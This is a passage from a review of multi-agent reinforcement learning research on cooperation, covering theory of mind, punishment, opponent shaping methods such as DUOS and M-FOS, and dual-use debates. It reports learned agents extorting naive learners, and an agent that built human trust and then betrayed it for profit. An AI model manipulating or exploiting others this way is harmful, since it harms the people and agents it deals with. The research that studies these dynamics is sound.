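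Jaques and colleagues (2019) instead reward an agent for social influence, which means changing what the other agents do. In one version, the agent measures this influence using a model of the others that it learns from their moves. The model has a limited role because the reward does not depend on whether the influence helps or harms anyone.

### Guilt and beliefs about beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others. Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, gave learning agents a simple form of it. Each agent keeps an estimate of how likely its co-player is to cooperate, and another of how likely the co-player thinks the agent is to cooperate. From these it calculates φ, the payoff that the co-player presumably expects. If the co-player receives only r, the agent's own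 reward falls by

θ(φ − r),

where θ is the agent's sensitivity to guilt. There is no penalty if the co-player receives φ or more.

In one of their Stag Hunts, hunting stag together gives each player 40, and hunting stag alone gives 0. A player who hunts hare gets 30 if the other hunts stag and 20 if both hunt hare. With the guilt weight θ at 200, an agent that believes its co-player expects 25 loses 1,000 in guilt if both hunt hare, which is more than any payoff in the game. Mutual hare hunting stops being an equilibrium once either agent believes the other expects more than 20.1.

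Two comparisons separate the effect of the beliefs from the effect of the guilt penalty. Some agents had the guilt penalty but never updated their estimate of what the co-player believed about them. They cooperated less than the full agents when both players started out unlikely to cooperate. On a four-by-four grid, they still learned to hunt stag. When the players started near the hares, these agents learned more slowly than the full agents but faster than inequity-averse ones. When the players started near the stag, all three types did about equally well. Ordinary learners failed from both starting points.

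In large groups, agents with the beliefs but no guilt penalty converged much more slowly than agents with both, and earned less. On this evidence, the guilt penalty makes agents cooperate and the beliefs help them do so sooner. Modelling the other players was also easy, because the agents knew the payoffs and observed after each episode whether each player had followed a cooperative policy.

Cooperation is already an equilibrium in the Stag Hunt, but the same guilt penalty could do harm in the prisoner's dilemma. A defector that expects the agent to cooperate expects a payoff of 0. If the agent defects too, both receive −2, and the agent also incurs a guilt penalty of 2θ because the defector received 2 less than it expected. If θ is above 1/2, the agent does better to cooperate and take −3. An accurate model of the defector's expectations would then make the agent easier to exploit.

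### Estimating what others earn

Inequity aversion requires access to other agents' rewards, which an agent outside a simulation would rarely have. In the method of Mohamed and colleagues, each agent instead learns a model that predicts its own reward from its observations and actions. It then applies this model to the other agents' observations and actions, which it can see during training, to estimate what it would have earned in their place.

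The agent uses the estimates to calculate a social preference, such as inequity aversion or benevolence, where benevolence rewards the agent when the others do well on average. It can learn from this preference by adding a social term to its reward. Alternatively, it can leave the reward unchanged and make an action more probable if the others' situation then turned out better than its own critic expected.

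Escape Room shows why the preference is necessary. With five agents, a door opens if at least three pull a lever at the same step. Each agent that pulls loses 1, and each agent at the open door earns 10, so the highest joint return is 17. An agent gains nothing from its own pull, so a selfish agent would have no reason to pull even if it knew exactly what the others earn. Ordinary learners did not cooperate and ended with a return of about 0. Benevolent agents reached 17 when the policy update used true rewards and 15.75 when it used estimates.

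The results for Cleanup show what the estimates add. The values are averages over eight training runs:

| Social preference | Information about others' rewards | Group's return | Poorest agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 248 | 5 |
| Benevolence | True rewards | 1,530 | 0 |
| Benevolence | Estimates, added to the reward | 1,512 | 0 |
| Benevolence | Estimates, in the policy update | 1,286 | 83 |
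| Inequity aversion | True rewards | 964 | 96 |
| Inequity aversion | Estimates, added to the reward, with look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 |

The second and third rows are the closest comparison because both use the preference in learning in the same way. Their returns differ by far less than the variation between runs, so the estimates were an adequate substitute for the true rewards. The rise from 248 is due to the preference itself.

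The higher return in the last row seems to come from modelling what others are about to earn, not from using estimates in place of true rewards. Only the agents in that row had a look-ahead, which adds to each player's running total the value that the agent's critic assigns to that player's current position. Without it, an agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor even though apples are about to grow for it, so agents that dislike being ahead stop eating. Removing the look-ahead roughly halved the group's return, which would put it below the 964 achieved with true rewards.

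With the look-ahead, cooperation among these inequity-averse agents collapsed when they could see only a 15-by-15 window around themselves, even though the reward estimates were as accurate as before. Removing the look-ahead partly restored cooperation.

In Commons Harvest, where seven agents have to leave enough apples unpicked for more to grow, estimated rewards were a poorer substitute for true ones. Benevolent agents that used estimates in the policy update had a return of 416, compared with 211 for ordinary learners and 657 for agents with true rewards. However, one agent took about 560 of the 657. The poorest agent did best under a control that only rescaled each agent's own reward, using no information about the others, so a fairer division in this game does not by itself show that agents care about one another's rewards.

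The method works best when all agents earn rewards for the same things. Mohamed and colleagues also tested Cleanup with two agents that valued apples twice as much as the other three did. The estimates of others' rewards were then wrong, but the groups still cooperated.

### Aiming punishment

A model can also help an agent decide whom to punish. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) first train a network to pick the co-player actions that would most reduce the agent's reward in a given situation. The network assigns a probability to each possible action, but this is not a forecast of what the co-player will do. The agent treats an action as defection if its probability is higher than it would be under a uniform choice.

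The agent then fines the defector in proportion to how harmful the network rates the action. In a public goods game with partial contributions, giving nothing drew the full fine, two small contributions drew 79% and 70% of it, and a full contribution drew none. Fining also lowers the punisher's own reward, so the agent tracks how often each co-player defects, and it punishes less often if earlier fines have not reduced the defections.

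The fines change the game enough to remove the dilemma. In the main public goods game, five players each decide whether to contribute 1 unit. The game triples the contributions and divides them equally, so a contributor gets back 0.6 of its own unit and loses 0.4. If each of the other four players fines a defector δ, the defector loses 4δ, so contributing is better whenever δ exceeds 0.1. In experiments, agents cooperated fully from δ = 0.3 upwards at every punishment cost tested. In the Coin Game, the fine for taking a coin of the other player's colour was up to 1.1, slightly more than the coin was worth.

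Tang and colleagues then replaced the trained network with an untrained one and, separately, fixed the probability of punishing at 1. The table gives the group's return before fines and punishment costs:

| Game | Full method | Untrained network | Always punish defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 24.63 | 0.01 | 24.62 |
| Snowdrift (clearing snow that blocks everyone) | 119.6 | 31.8 | 119.5 |
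| Stag Hunt | 18.96 | 0.01 | 18.96 |
| Foraging | 439.3 | 60.6 | 438.8 |

Fines produce cooperation only if they fall on the right actions, and the trained network determines where they fall. The adaptive probability made almost no difference here because these agents soon stopped defecting and had little to punish, though it did reduce wasted punishment of programs that always defect.

This is strong evidence that detecting defection helps, though in the Coin Game a hand-written rule against taking the other colour might work as well. The agents also did not have to decide whether punishing was worthwhile, because the method imposes the fines automatically. Most agents that had to learn when to punish failed to cooperate. In the Coin Game, LOLA agents and agents rewarded for social influence took fewer coins of the other colour, but still took some.

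### Taking the co-player's place

Morri and colleagues use their latent model to estimate how a move affects the co-player without observing the co-player's reward. Their agent learns Q(a, b), the value to itself of playing a while the co-player plays b. To judge a move a, it predicts the co-player's move b̂ and imagines that the two have swapped places. Its cooperative value for the move is

Q(a, b) + αQ(b̂, a),

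where α is the weight on the co-player's imagined payoff. A second policy, for retaliation, subtracts the imagined payoff instead of adding it. Both players need the same actions and broadly the same incentives, but their payoffs can differ in size.

Their prisoner's dilemma gives each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. In a single round, cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 whatever the co-player does. It also raises the payoff the agent imagines for the co-player by 3, from 0 to 3 if the agent predicts cooperation and from 1 to 4 if it predicts defection. The agent therefore cooperates when α is above 1/3, whichever move it predicts. Its concern for the co-player's payoff produces the cooperation, and its prediction has no effect unless that prediction varies with the agent's own move.

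Two such agents reached the highest joint reward in the iterated versions of the prisoner's dilemma, the Stag Hunt and the Traveler's Dilemma. Against a selfish PPO agent, unconditional cooperation left the agent open to exploitation. Morri and colleagues therefore added a rule for switching to the retaliating policy:

| Game | Cooperative policy only: agent, PPO | Joint reward with switching | Joint reward of two PPO agents | Highest joint reward |
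|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.7, 3.7 | 5.99 | 2 | 6 |
| Stag Hunt | 2.9, 3.8 | 7.98 | 4 | 8 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 4.9, 8.5 | 16.8 | 14 | 20 |

The switching agent in this table learned both policies while playing. At each step it compares the value of the co-player's actual move with the value expected if the co-player had followed the agent's own cooperative policy. It adds up the shortfalls, and when the total passes a threshold, it retaliates for a fixed number of steps.

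Retaliation makes the PPO agent cooperate, but the decision of when to retaliate does not depend on the latent model. The imagined payoff αQ(b̂, a) depends on the agent's move and the predicted reply, not on what the co-player actually did, so it is the same on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. The agent detects defection from the observed move and its own value estimates. Morri and colleagues did not test a version without the latent model, so their results do not show whether it contributes to cooperation.

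In CleanUp-Lite, the small version of Cleanup that Meulemans and colleagues introduced, switching was less useful. Two PPO agents earned 14 together. A PPO agent earned 18 with a cooperative partner and 16 with a switching one, but results varied enough between runs that these differences are uncertain. The switching agent zapped its partner much more often, and a zapped player is frozen and cannot clean.

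### Knowing who the partner is

All these methods use a model to change what the agent values or whom it punishes. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) left rewards unchanged and varied what agents could observe. In its main test of information, 32 Q-learning agents chose partners and played the prisoner's dilemma with them. Every agent saw its partner's last 1, 5 or 10 moves, and in half the settings it also saw the partner's ID number.

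With a one-move history, adding the identity sharply reduced mutual cooperation, to below 30% of games. With a history of 5 or 10 moves, mutual cooperation was above 50% and no longer clearly different from the results without the identity.

Son and colleagues attribute this to how much each side has to learn. A defector that recognises individuals can pick one victim and learn to defect against it. Cooperators attract many partners, so they have to learn separately to retaliate against each one that exploits them. If agents see only the last move, what they learn about one defector applies to every defector. In experiments by Weis and colleagues, labels that revealed the partner's identity also led to defection.

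Without identities, agents also took longer to reach stable cooperation when they saw 5 or 10 past moves than when they saw only the last one. From the last move alone, a defector cannot tell an unconditional cooperator from one that retaliates, so it risks exploiting a partner that will retaliate. With a longer record, defectors can avoid partners that have retaliated before, until most of the remaining cooperators have also learned to retaliate.

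In a separate experiment, Son and colleagues placed the agents on a network and matched them with random neighbours. Agents in dense networks mostly ended up defecting against each other. An agent with many neighbours is less likely to meet the same strategy twice in a row, so it has less to gain from building cooperation with a partner that reciprocates.

### Matching the depth of reasoning

An agent can model its co-player's model of itself, and can extend this reasoning to a third level and beyond. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, tested whether greater depth helps agents built on a language model. A level-0 agent treats its partner as part of the environment, a level-1 agent assumes that its partner is at level 0, and a level-2 agent assumes that its partner is at level 1. Every task was a coordination task in which both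 agents received the same reward, so neither had a reason to exploit the other.

In the simplest task, two agents choose between A and B for 15 rounds and earn 5 points each whenever their choices differ. They start with the same choice. Two level-0 agents each respond to the other's last move by switching, so they match again. Two level-1 agents each expect the other to switch, so both stay and also match again. If a level-0 agent meets a level-1 agent, the level-0 agent switches, the level-1 agent stays, and their choices differ from then on.

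When agents could see only the last move, every pair one level apart scored the maximum of 75, and every other pair scored 0. The pattern was the same in harder tasks. In a cooking game limited to 100 steps, pairs one level apart averaged 44 to 51 steps, while the others averaged 84 to 99 or ran out of time. A level-2 agent did no better than a level-0 agent if its partner reasoned at the wrong depth.

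Mu and colleagues also built an agent that estimates its partner's level from how well each level predicts the partner's moves. It scored between 70 and 75 with partners at all three levels. But one version scored 0 when paired with a copy of itself, because each copy kept adjusting to the other in the same way. A version that chose between levels partly at random scored 68 with a copy of itself.

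Matching mattered less when there were three options and the language model's output was more random. The study shows that a wrong model of a partner's reasoning can prevent cooperation even when the agents' interests coincide, but it leaves open what a correct model would do when agents can gain by exploiting each other.

### Agents that stop re-evaluating

Huang, Ling and colleagues argue that constant prediction can itself undermine cooperation. In their grid Stag Hunt, they compared agents that update their beliefs and choose a target again at every step with agents that plan once, at the start, and then pursue the same animal. Catching a stag took four hunters. Hares were worth 1, and scores are on a normalised scale:

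| How often agents plan | Stag worth 10 to each hunter | Stag worth 50 to each hunter |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 0.607 | 0.716 |
| At regular intervals, 10% of steps | 0.505 | 0.724 |
| Only in the first 10% of steps | 0.562 | 0.684 |
| Once, at the start | 0.510 | 0.782 |

Planning only once worked best when stags were worth 50, but clearly worse than constant planning when they were worth 10. Planning less often without stopping brought no clear gain at either value, so the results do not support a general rule that less prediction is better.

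Huang, Ling and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gain at 50. First, agents that keep re-evaluating may abandon a joint hunt because of a chance movement, which fits with how sharply their beliefs respond to a single step. Second, committed agents are easier for others to predict. The second reason cannot explain the result if every agent in the group plans only once, because no agent then uses the others' later moves.

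In a group where some agents always pursue stags and the rest keep planning, the planners can predict where the committed hunters are heading and join them. When a stag took only two hunters, committed agents lowered the group's payoff, because the planners could already coordinate without their help. When it took five or six, each additional committed agent helped. Groups needed more committed agents in 10-step episodes than in 50-step ones, because planners had less time to infer the others' targets. In another experiment, agents varied in how long they stayed committed, and the most committed usually earned less than the least committed.

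Commitment helps in the Stag Hunt because a selfish agent does best by joining a committed hunter, but in the prisoner's dilemma a selfish agent does best by defecting. Huang, Ling and colleagues show that in a large population of committed cooperators and reward-maximising agents, all the reward-maximisers end up defecting, so cooperation falls to the share of agents committed to it.

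## Whether better models bring cooperation or exploitation

A selfish agent with an accurate model of its co-player can cooperate with tit-for-tat and exploit an unconditional cooperator. Some researchers expect agents that understand one another better to find good outcomes more often and to sustain them. Others point out that the same understanding also helps agents deceive, extort and coerce one another, and argue that research should favour skills that reliably raise welfare.

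### The dual-use argument

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), an early agenda for the field, treats understanding other agents as one of the main capabilities behind cooperation. Players often fail to cooperate because their information is incomplete or wrong, and understanding helps with that. The agenda does not present understanding as a complete solution. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, both players already know all the relevant facts, but they lack a way to commit to cooperating only if the other does.

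The agenda also acknowledges that these capabilities are dual-use, meaning they can be used for harm as well as good. Knowing a target's weaknesses helps an agent coerce it, and an agent that can make credible promises can also make credible threats.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in this field, treats dual use as a reason to choose projects selectively. In the foundation's March 2022 talk *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI*, Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin argued for prioritizing skills that "robustly lead to improvements in social welfare" over those that are "dangerously dual-use". They called this differential progress on cooperative intelligence.

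The grant priorities in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* follow the same idea. They distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, and favour measures that separate desirable uses of a capability from undesirable ones. They also invite work on how unequal capabilities affect cooperation.

*Back-fire Risks*, a course unit from the Cooperative AI Foundation, classes essentially every capability that gives an agent influence over others as dual-use, including theory of mind, commitment, punishment and opponent shaping. It illustrates differential progress with fast cars and seat belts, where the number of deaths depends on which arrives first. According to the unit, nobody yet has a clear answer about the right order for cooperative AI.

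*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* responds with the "Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial", which holds that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to raise welfare overall. The paper argues that in many cases the benefit to those who cooperate will outweigh the harm to outsiders. It also argues that coercive skills tend to cancel out when everyone acquires them, much as training both players in chess leaves the balance between them unchanged, while gains in cooperative skill add up. As historical support, it cites the success of larger cooperative structures, from multicellular organisms to states, over smaller parasitic ones.

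The forum post *Cooperative AI* argues that, because others are developing these capabilities anyway, the field does more good by studying them and promoting their beneficial uses than by avoiding them.

The cancelling argument depends on skill spreading fairly evenly and on coercion transferring wealth without destroying much of it. The agenda says that the argument is strongest for transfers, though it expresses hope that deterrence will limit destructive coercion. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect more capable agents to get better at coordinating when they share a goal, but warn that greater capability may worsen conflict when their goals differ.

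### A learning rule found by training

Lee and colleagues provide a direct test with DUOS, short for Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping. They found this rule by meta-learning, which means that they trained a learning rule over many runs instead of writing it by hand. In games with two actions, DUOS works as follows:

1. The agent starts with a random memory-one policy and plays a match of 20 rounds.
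2. A network receives a summary of the match for each of five situations, the opening move and the four possible previous joint actions. The summary covers how often the situation arose, how often the partner chose each action, the agent's own policy and its average reward. The network also keeps a memory of earlier matches.
3. The network outputs a change to the log-odds of cooperating in each situation, and the agent plays the next match with the new policy.

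The agent sees its partner's moves but not its policy, parameters, rewards or learning rule. During meta-training, the program adds random noise to the changes. It then reinforces the changes that led to more reward over the rest of a 100-match run than the agent earned in three other runs with the same starting policies. In the first stage of training, copies of DUOS and naive learners each had a weight of 40%, while programs that almost always cooperate and programs that almost always defect each had 10%.

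In these experiments, players in the IPD each score 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector scores 5 and a lone cooperator 0. When DUOS meets a naive learner, both begin by cooperating in about half the rounds. By the fiftieth match, the naive learner cooperates in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%.

Lee and colleagues tested whether DUOS's final policy was enough to produce this result by replaying the runs with that policy fixed from the first match. The naive learner ended up cooperating in only 14.1% of rounds. DUOS therefore drew the learner into cooperating by changing its policy over time, which is strong evidence of opponent shaping.

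The naive learner had better information than DUOS about its partner's current play. After each match it received DUOS's exact policy and calculated its own gradient exactly, while DUOS had to rely on the moves it had observed. But the learner's update treated DUOS's policy as fixed, so an accurate model of DUOS's current behaviour did not prevent DUOS from exploiting how it learned.

### Is the exploited learner still better off?

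An exploited player might still gain compared with mutual defection. Press and Dyson's simulations of extortion used the same payoffs, so the results are directly comparable:

| Situation | Learner's reward per round | Partner's reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation | 3 | 3 |
| Against a fixed extortioner with factor 5 | 1.59 | 3.94 |
| Against DUOS's final policy, held fixed | 1.15 | 1.42 |
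| Mutual defection | 1 | 1 |
| Against DUOS, all 50 matches | 0.90 | 3.96 |
| Against DUOS, last match | 0.56 | 4.39 |

The two cooperation rates and DUOS's reward imply that DUOS cooperated almost only in rounds where the learner did too. The learner therefore earned 3 in about 16.4% of rounds, 1 in the 7.1% where both defected, and nothing in the remaining 76.5%, which gives the average of 0.56 in the last row.

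The naive learner is therefore worse off than under mutual defection, even though it could have guaranteed itself at least 1 per round by always defecting. DUOS can push the learner below that level because it has switched to another policy by the time the learner has adjusted to the previous one, whereas a fixed extortioner cannot do so once its partner has found its best reply. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* gives a similar reason why M-FOS could also push a naive learner below the mutual-defection payoff.

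The joint reward rises from 2 under mutual defection to 4.86 with DUOS, even though one of the two players loses. Whether shaping improves welfare therefore depends partly on whether welfare means the total reward or requires that nobody ends up worse off.

### How selfish is the cooperation between copies?

Two copies of DUOS cooperate in 93.4% of rounds over 50 matches, and in 99.8% by the end. Copies from separate training runs cooperate in much the same way.

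However, the training objective removes the dilemma between copies. When DUOS trains against itself, each copy receives the average of their two rewards. If only one copy defects, its reward is 5 and the other's is 0, so each receives 2.5. Each receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Cooperating is therefore the better move whatever the other copy does.

Lee and colleagues point out that because the game is symmetric and both copies use the same rule, the average is also what one copy can expect to earn. This gives a designer good reason to use the average when choosing one rule for everybody, but the average doesn't show whether a single agent could gain by using a different rule.

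In the tournament, a second DUOS earned more against DUOS than any other entrant did, with 2.93 per round compared with 2.76 for LOLA and 2.00 for M-FOS. An agent trained to maximise its own reward against DUOS earned only about 0.08 more per round than tit-for-tat would have. These results suggest that once others use DUOS, a selfish player has little reason to choose another of the methods tested. They don't show that selfish training would have led to DUOS.

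Lee and colleagues trained pairs of M-FOS agents on their own rewards, using Lu and colleagues' schedule, which gradually replaces naive partners with other M-FOS agents. The pairs earned 2.99 per round, almost the full reward for mutual cooperation. The M-FOS agents in the tournament had trained only against naive learners, and their rewards against copies of themselves were among the lowest of all entrants. Whether M-FOS agents cooperate with each other can therefore depend on the partners they trained with.

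### Five games against other methods

Lee and colleagues entered DUOS in tournaments in five games. In the matrix games, each pair of methods played 128 runs of 50 matches. A method's score was its average reward against the other entrants, so play against copies did not count. To combine games with different payoffs, they rescaled the scores so that the best entrant in each game had 1 and the worst had 0. Only four methods played all five games:

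| Method | IPD | Matching Pennies | Chicken | Stag Hunt | Coin Game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| SHAPER | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| M-FOS | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Naive learner | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

SHAPER, like M-FOS, learns over many episodes how to influence its partner. In Chicken and the Stag Hunt, DUOS used the rule it had learned in the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

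DUOS came first overall but won only the IPD outright. Even there, it earned less than its partner in six of eight pairings. It won because agents are scored on their own reward, not their margin over the partner. Exploiting the naive learner helped, but without those gains DUOS would still have come first, with 1.93 per round against 1.83 for LOLA.

### Equal skill does not guarantee cooperation

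The essay *opponent shaping as a model for manipulation and cooperation* argues that agents of equal skill can reach stable cooperation, while a more skilled agent may exploit a weaker one. DUOS fits this pattern, since it cooperates with its copies and exploits naive learners. But copies have more in common than their level of skill, because they also respond to each other's moves in the same way. Pairings between different methods in the IPD show that equal skill is not enough:

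| Pairing | First player's reward | Second player's reward |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA and naive learner | 2.90 | 2.60 |
| DUOS and LOLA | 2.58 | 2.76 |
| DUOS and naive learner | 3.96 | 0.90 |
| M-FOS and SHAPER | 1.42 | 1.35 |
| LOLA and POLA | 1.34 | 1.39 |

M-FOS and SHAPER can both exploit naive learners. When they play each other, their coercive skills cancel out, as the argument in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* predicts, but neither earns much more than the reward of 1 for mutual defection. LOLA and the naive learner, a pair with very unequal skill, earned the highest joint reward.

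These results are compatible with the finding by Meulemans and colleagues and by Weis and colleagues that mutual extortion can lead to cooperation. In their experiments, the two extortioners kept training against each other, whereas M-FOS and SHAPER had finished training against naive learners before they met.

An agent may also misjudge its partner's skill. The essay on opponent shaping warns that an agent might start a damaging conflict by trying to exploit a partner it wrongly believes is weaker. It adds that agents could gain by pretending to be weak, which would make such mistakes more likely.

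### The cost of resisting

Something similar happened in Chicken, where a crash gives both drivers 0. M-FOS and SHAPER had learned to drive straight, and DUOS did not give way. Against M-FOS, DUOS earned 0.11 per round and M-FOS 0.30. Every round without a crash gives the two players a combined reward of at least 5, so they must have crashed in about 92% of rounds. DUOS and SHAPER crashed slightly more often.

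Lee and colleagues suggest that M-FOS and SHAPER behave this way because they trained only against naive learners, which swerve. When the two played each other, they crashed in about 94% of rounds. The cancelling argument is weakest in this destructive case, where neither agent gained an advantage and both did much worse than if either had swerved. The naive learner came second of seven in Chicken because it gave way to M-FOS and SHAPER and earned 0.98 against each.

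DUOS would also have earned more by giving way. Lee and colleagues trained a version specifically for Chicken, which swerved when it met M-FOS and earned 0.98 instead of 0.11. But swerving rewarded M-FOS's aggression, raising its average score in the tournament from 1.60 to 2.31. The Chicken version was also easier to exploit. An agent trained against it earned 0.89 more per round than tit-for-tat did, compared with 0.02 more against the version that refused to swerve.

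Refusing to give way can change a partner's behaviour only if the partner learns from it. Similarly, the Cooperative AI Foundation says that punitiveness can promote cooperation in one context and conflict in another. People sometimes punish extortioners even when doing so leaves them worse off, but according to *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, agents that trained alongside M-FOS agents did not learn to do this, except possibly when they were M-FOS agents themselves.

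Some agents cannot avoid exploitation even when they recognize it. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) examines agents that give a fixed weight to their partner's outcomes. When an agent with a weight of 0.6 met one with a weight of 0, the first cooperated and the second defected, scoring 5 points more per round. An agent can infer that its partner gives no weight to its outcomes, but better predictions don't enable it to stop cooperating while its own weight stays fixed.

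### Training against exploiters

Lee and colleagues tried to make DUOS harder to exploit by training it against agents that had learned to exploit it. In each of six rounds, they froze DUOS and trained a new agent to maximise its own reward against it. This agent could see DUOS's current policy before choosing its own. They then trained DUOS further against a mixture of partners in which these exploiters had a weight of 30%.

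The clearest benefit was in repeated Matching Pennies, a zero-sum game. The amount an exploiter could gain fell from 0.376 to 0.144 per round, and DUOS went from winning three of its six pairings to winning all six. In the IPD, the exploiter's possible gain fell only from 0.106 to 0.078, a change small enough to be due to chance, and DUOS's tournament score barely changed. Its scores in Chicken and the Stag Hunt after 50 matches did not clearly change either.

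The difference makes sense given the payoffs. In Matching Pennies, DUOS loses whatever an exploiter gains. In the IPD, an agent that maximises its own reward against DUOS may do best by cooperating, so training against such an agent need not teach DUOS much about resisting exploitation.

### How the payoffs limit exploitation

M-FOS trained against naive learners in each game, so its results show how much the outcome depends on the game itself:

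| Game | M-FOS's reward | Naive learner's reward | Reward if both cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPD | 3.88 | 1.08 | 3 |
| Chicken | 3.91 | 0.98 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 3.93 | 3.94 | 4 |

In the IPD and Chicken, M-FOS earned more than mutual cooperation would have given it by exploiting the naive learner. In the Stag Hunt, a player earns more than its partner only by hunting hare while the partner hunts stag, and it then earns 3 instead of the 4 it would get if both hunted stag. Influencing the partner is therefore useful mainly for getting both players to hunt stag. DUOS earned more than its partner in every Stag Hunt pairing, by between 0.07 and 0.87 per round. It still finished fifth of seven because the leading methods more often hunted stag together when paired with one another.

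The table also shows that exploitation doesn't always leave a learner worse off than mutual defection. In the IPD, the naive learner got slightly more against M-FOS than the 1 from mutual defection, though it had got less than that against DUOS. In Chicken, the naive learner's 0.98 was far better than the 0 from a crash.

The version of DUOS used in the Coin Game is different, because the game has too many states for the rule to adjust each one separately. This version only multiplies an ordinary policy-gradient step by a number between −1 and 1, which depends on which coins the two players last collected. After training, every multiplier was between 0.99 and 1.00, so DUOS had become an ordinary learner. It came third of five, behind SHAPER and M-FOS, both of which earned more than DUOS when playing against it.

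Lee and colleagues think this form of rule is probably too limited to shape a partner. When they trained a rule of the same form only against copies of itself, it earned 0.075 per step in self-play, compared with 0.014 for the tournament version. With a cooperative partner, this form of rule can therefore do better than ordinary learning, so the mixture of training partners may also have limited the tournament version.

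### Which earlier results could other researchers reproduce?

Before the tournament, Lee and colleagues checked their implementations of the other methods against the original papers, and in nearly every case they set the pass mark in advance:

| Method | Result they tried to reproduce | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Cooperation between two LOLA agents in the IPD | −1.04 per round, against −1.06 originally |
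| M-FOS | Exploiting a naive learner in the IPD | About −0.47 per round, against −0.51 originally |
| SHAPER | High reward in the IPD | 2.97, just below the pass mark of 3.15 |
| Reciprocator | Shaping in the IPD | 0 of 8 runs with the published formula, 8 of 8 with the released code |
| COALA-PG | Exploiting naive learners | Passed |
| COALA-PG | Training in mixed groups | Failed |
| LOQA | Learned policy in the IPD | 1 of 3 runs with the published settings, 0 of 3 with the released ones |
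| Advantage Alignment | Learned policy in the IPD | 0 of 6 runs |
| M-FOS | Cooperation between M-FOS agents in the Coin Game | 1 of 3 runs |

(Reciprocator is a method that adds a reward tied to the partner's returns.)

Lee and colleagues left LOQA and Advantage Alignment out of the tournament, although both had produced reciprocal cooperation in their original papers. They entered COALA-PG only in the IPD, using the version trained to exploit naive learners. The tournament may therefore understate how well shaping agents can cooperate.

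Most results on exploiting naive learners could be reproduced, but several on cooperation between learners could not. These failures don't show that the original findings are wrong. COALA-PG has no public code, so Lee and colleagues had to reconstruct it. The released code for Advantage Alignment doesn't cover its IPD experiment, and the paper doesn't state the payoffs. But the failures do leave some of the evidence for cooperation less secure than the evidence for exploitation. The less secure evidence includes the finding by Meulemans and colleagues that training in mixed groups leads to cooperation.

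### Changing the objective instead of the skill

A shaping agent can also use its skill to benefit its partner. *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* describes a version of M-FOS that differs from the exploitative one only in its objective, which is to maximise the average reward of both players. This version led every partner tested to full mutual cooperation.

The essay on opponent shaping describes similar evidence from people. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained agents on a simulation of how people learn, then tested them on real participants. An agent with a selfish objective built trust and then betrayed it for profit, while one with a fair objective guided participants towards equal outcomes.

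These results support the foundation's distinction between what a system can do and what it tends to do, and they make it harder to classify opponent shaping itself as safe or dangerous. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* suggests looking for capabilities whose design favours cooperation. For example, an agent can ignore messages that don't benefit it, and a contract that needs everyone's consent is harder to use as a threat than a one-sided commitment.

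However, designers may have little reason to choose a fair objective. *Cooperative Agents*, another unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's course, points out that most people and companies would prefer an assistant that protects their own interests to one that always puts the common good first. According to *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, opponents could respond by adopting stronger shaping methods themselves, but this would favour those who can afford the computing power. They could also learn to detect extortion, then punish the extortioner, refuse to deal with it, or report it to a trusted authority.

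## Whether agents trained apart can cooperate

Many of the results so far come from self-play, where agents meet their training partners or copies of themselves. But two companies might train their agents separately, so the agents first meet in deployment. Researchers simulate this with cross-play, which pairs agents from different training runs. DUOS agents from different runs cooperated in the IPD, but agents trained separately find it harder to cooperate in other games.

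### Conventions that strangers lack

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives a minimal example. Two agents each send one of two symbols, and they score 1 if the symbols match and 0 otherwise. A pair that trains together can settle on either symbol and will then always score 1. If half of all training runs settle on each symbol, agents from different runs match only half the time and average 0.5, a drop that their perfect self-play scores don't reveal.

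Larger games can have the same problem. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025), one player picks a row of a large payoff table, the other picks a column, and both receive the number in that cell. With a table of dimension 50, every method tested did well in self-play and much worse in cross-play. But agents trained separately can still work well together. The driving agents in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) came from five training runs and did about as well with agents from other runs as with their own partners.

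*Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) credits Hu and colleagues (2020) with introducing zero-shot coordination, the search for learning rules whose separately trained agents work well together when they first meet. In all these coordination games, the designers would accept any convention that works, as long as both agents follow it. When interests conflict, the players also care which one they adopt.

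### Two good outcomes and no agreement

Suppose two people want to go to a concert together. The row player prefers Bach and the column player prefers Stravinsky:

| | Column chooses Bach | Column chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |

Both shared concerts are Nash equilibria. Both are also Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other outcome gives one player more without giving the other less. If the players repeat the game, their average rewards depend on the norm each agent learned in training:

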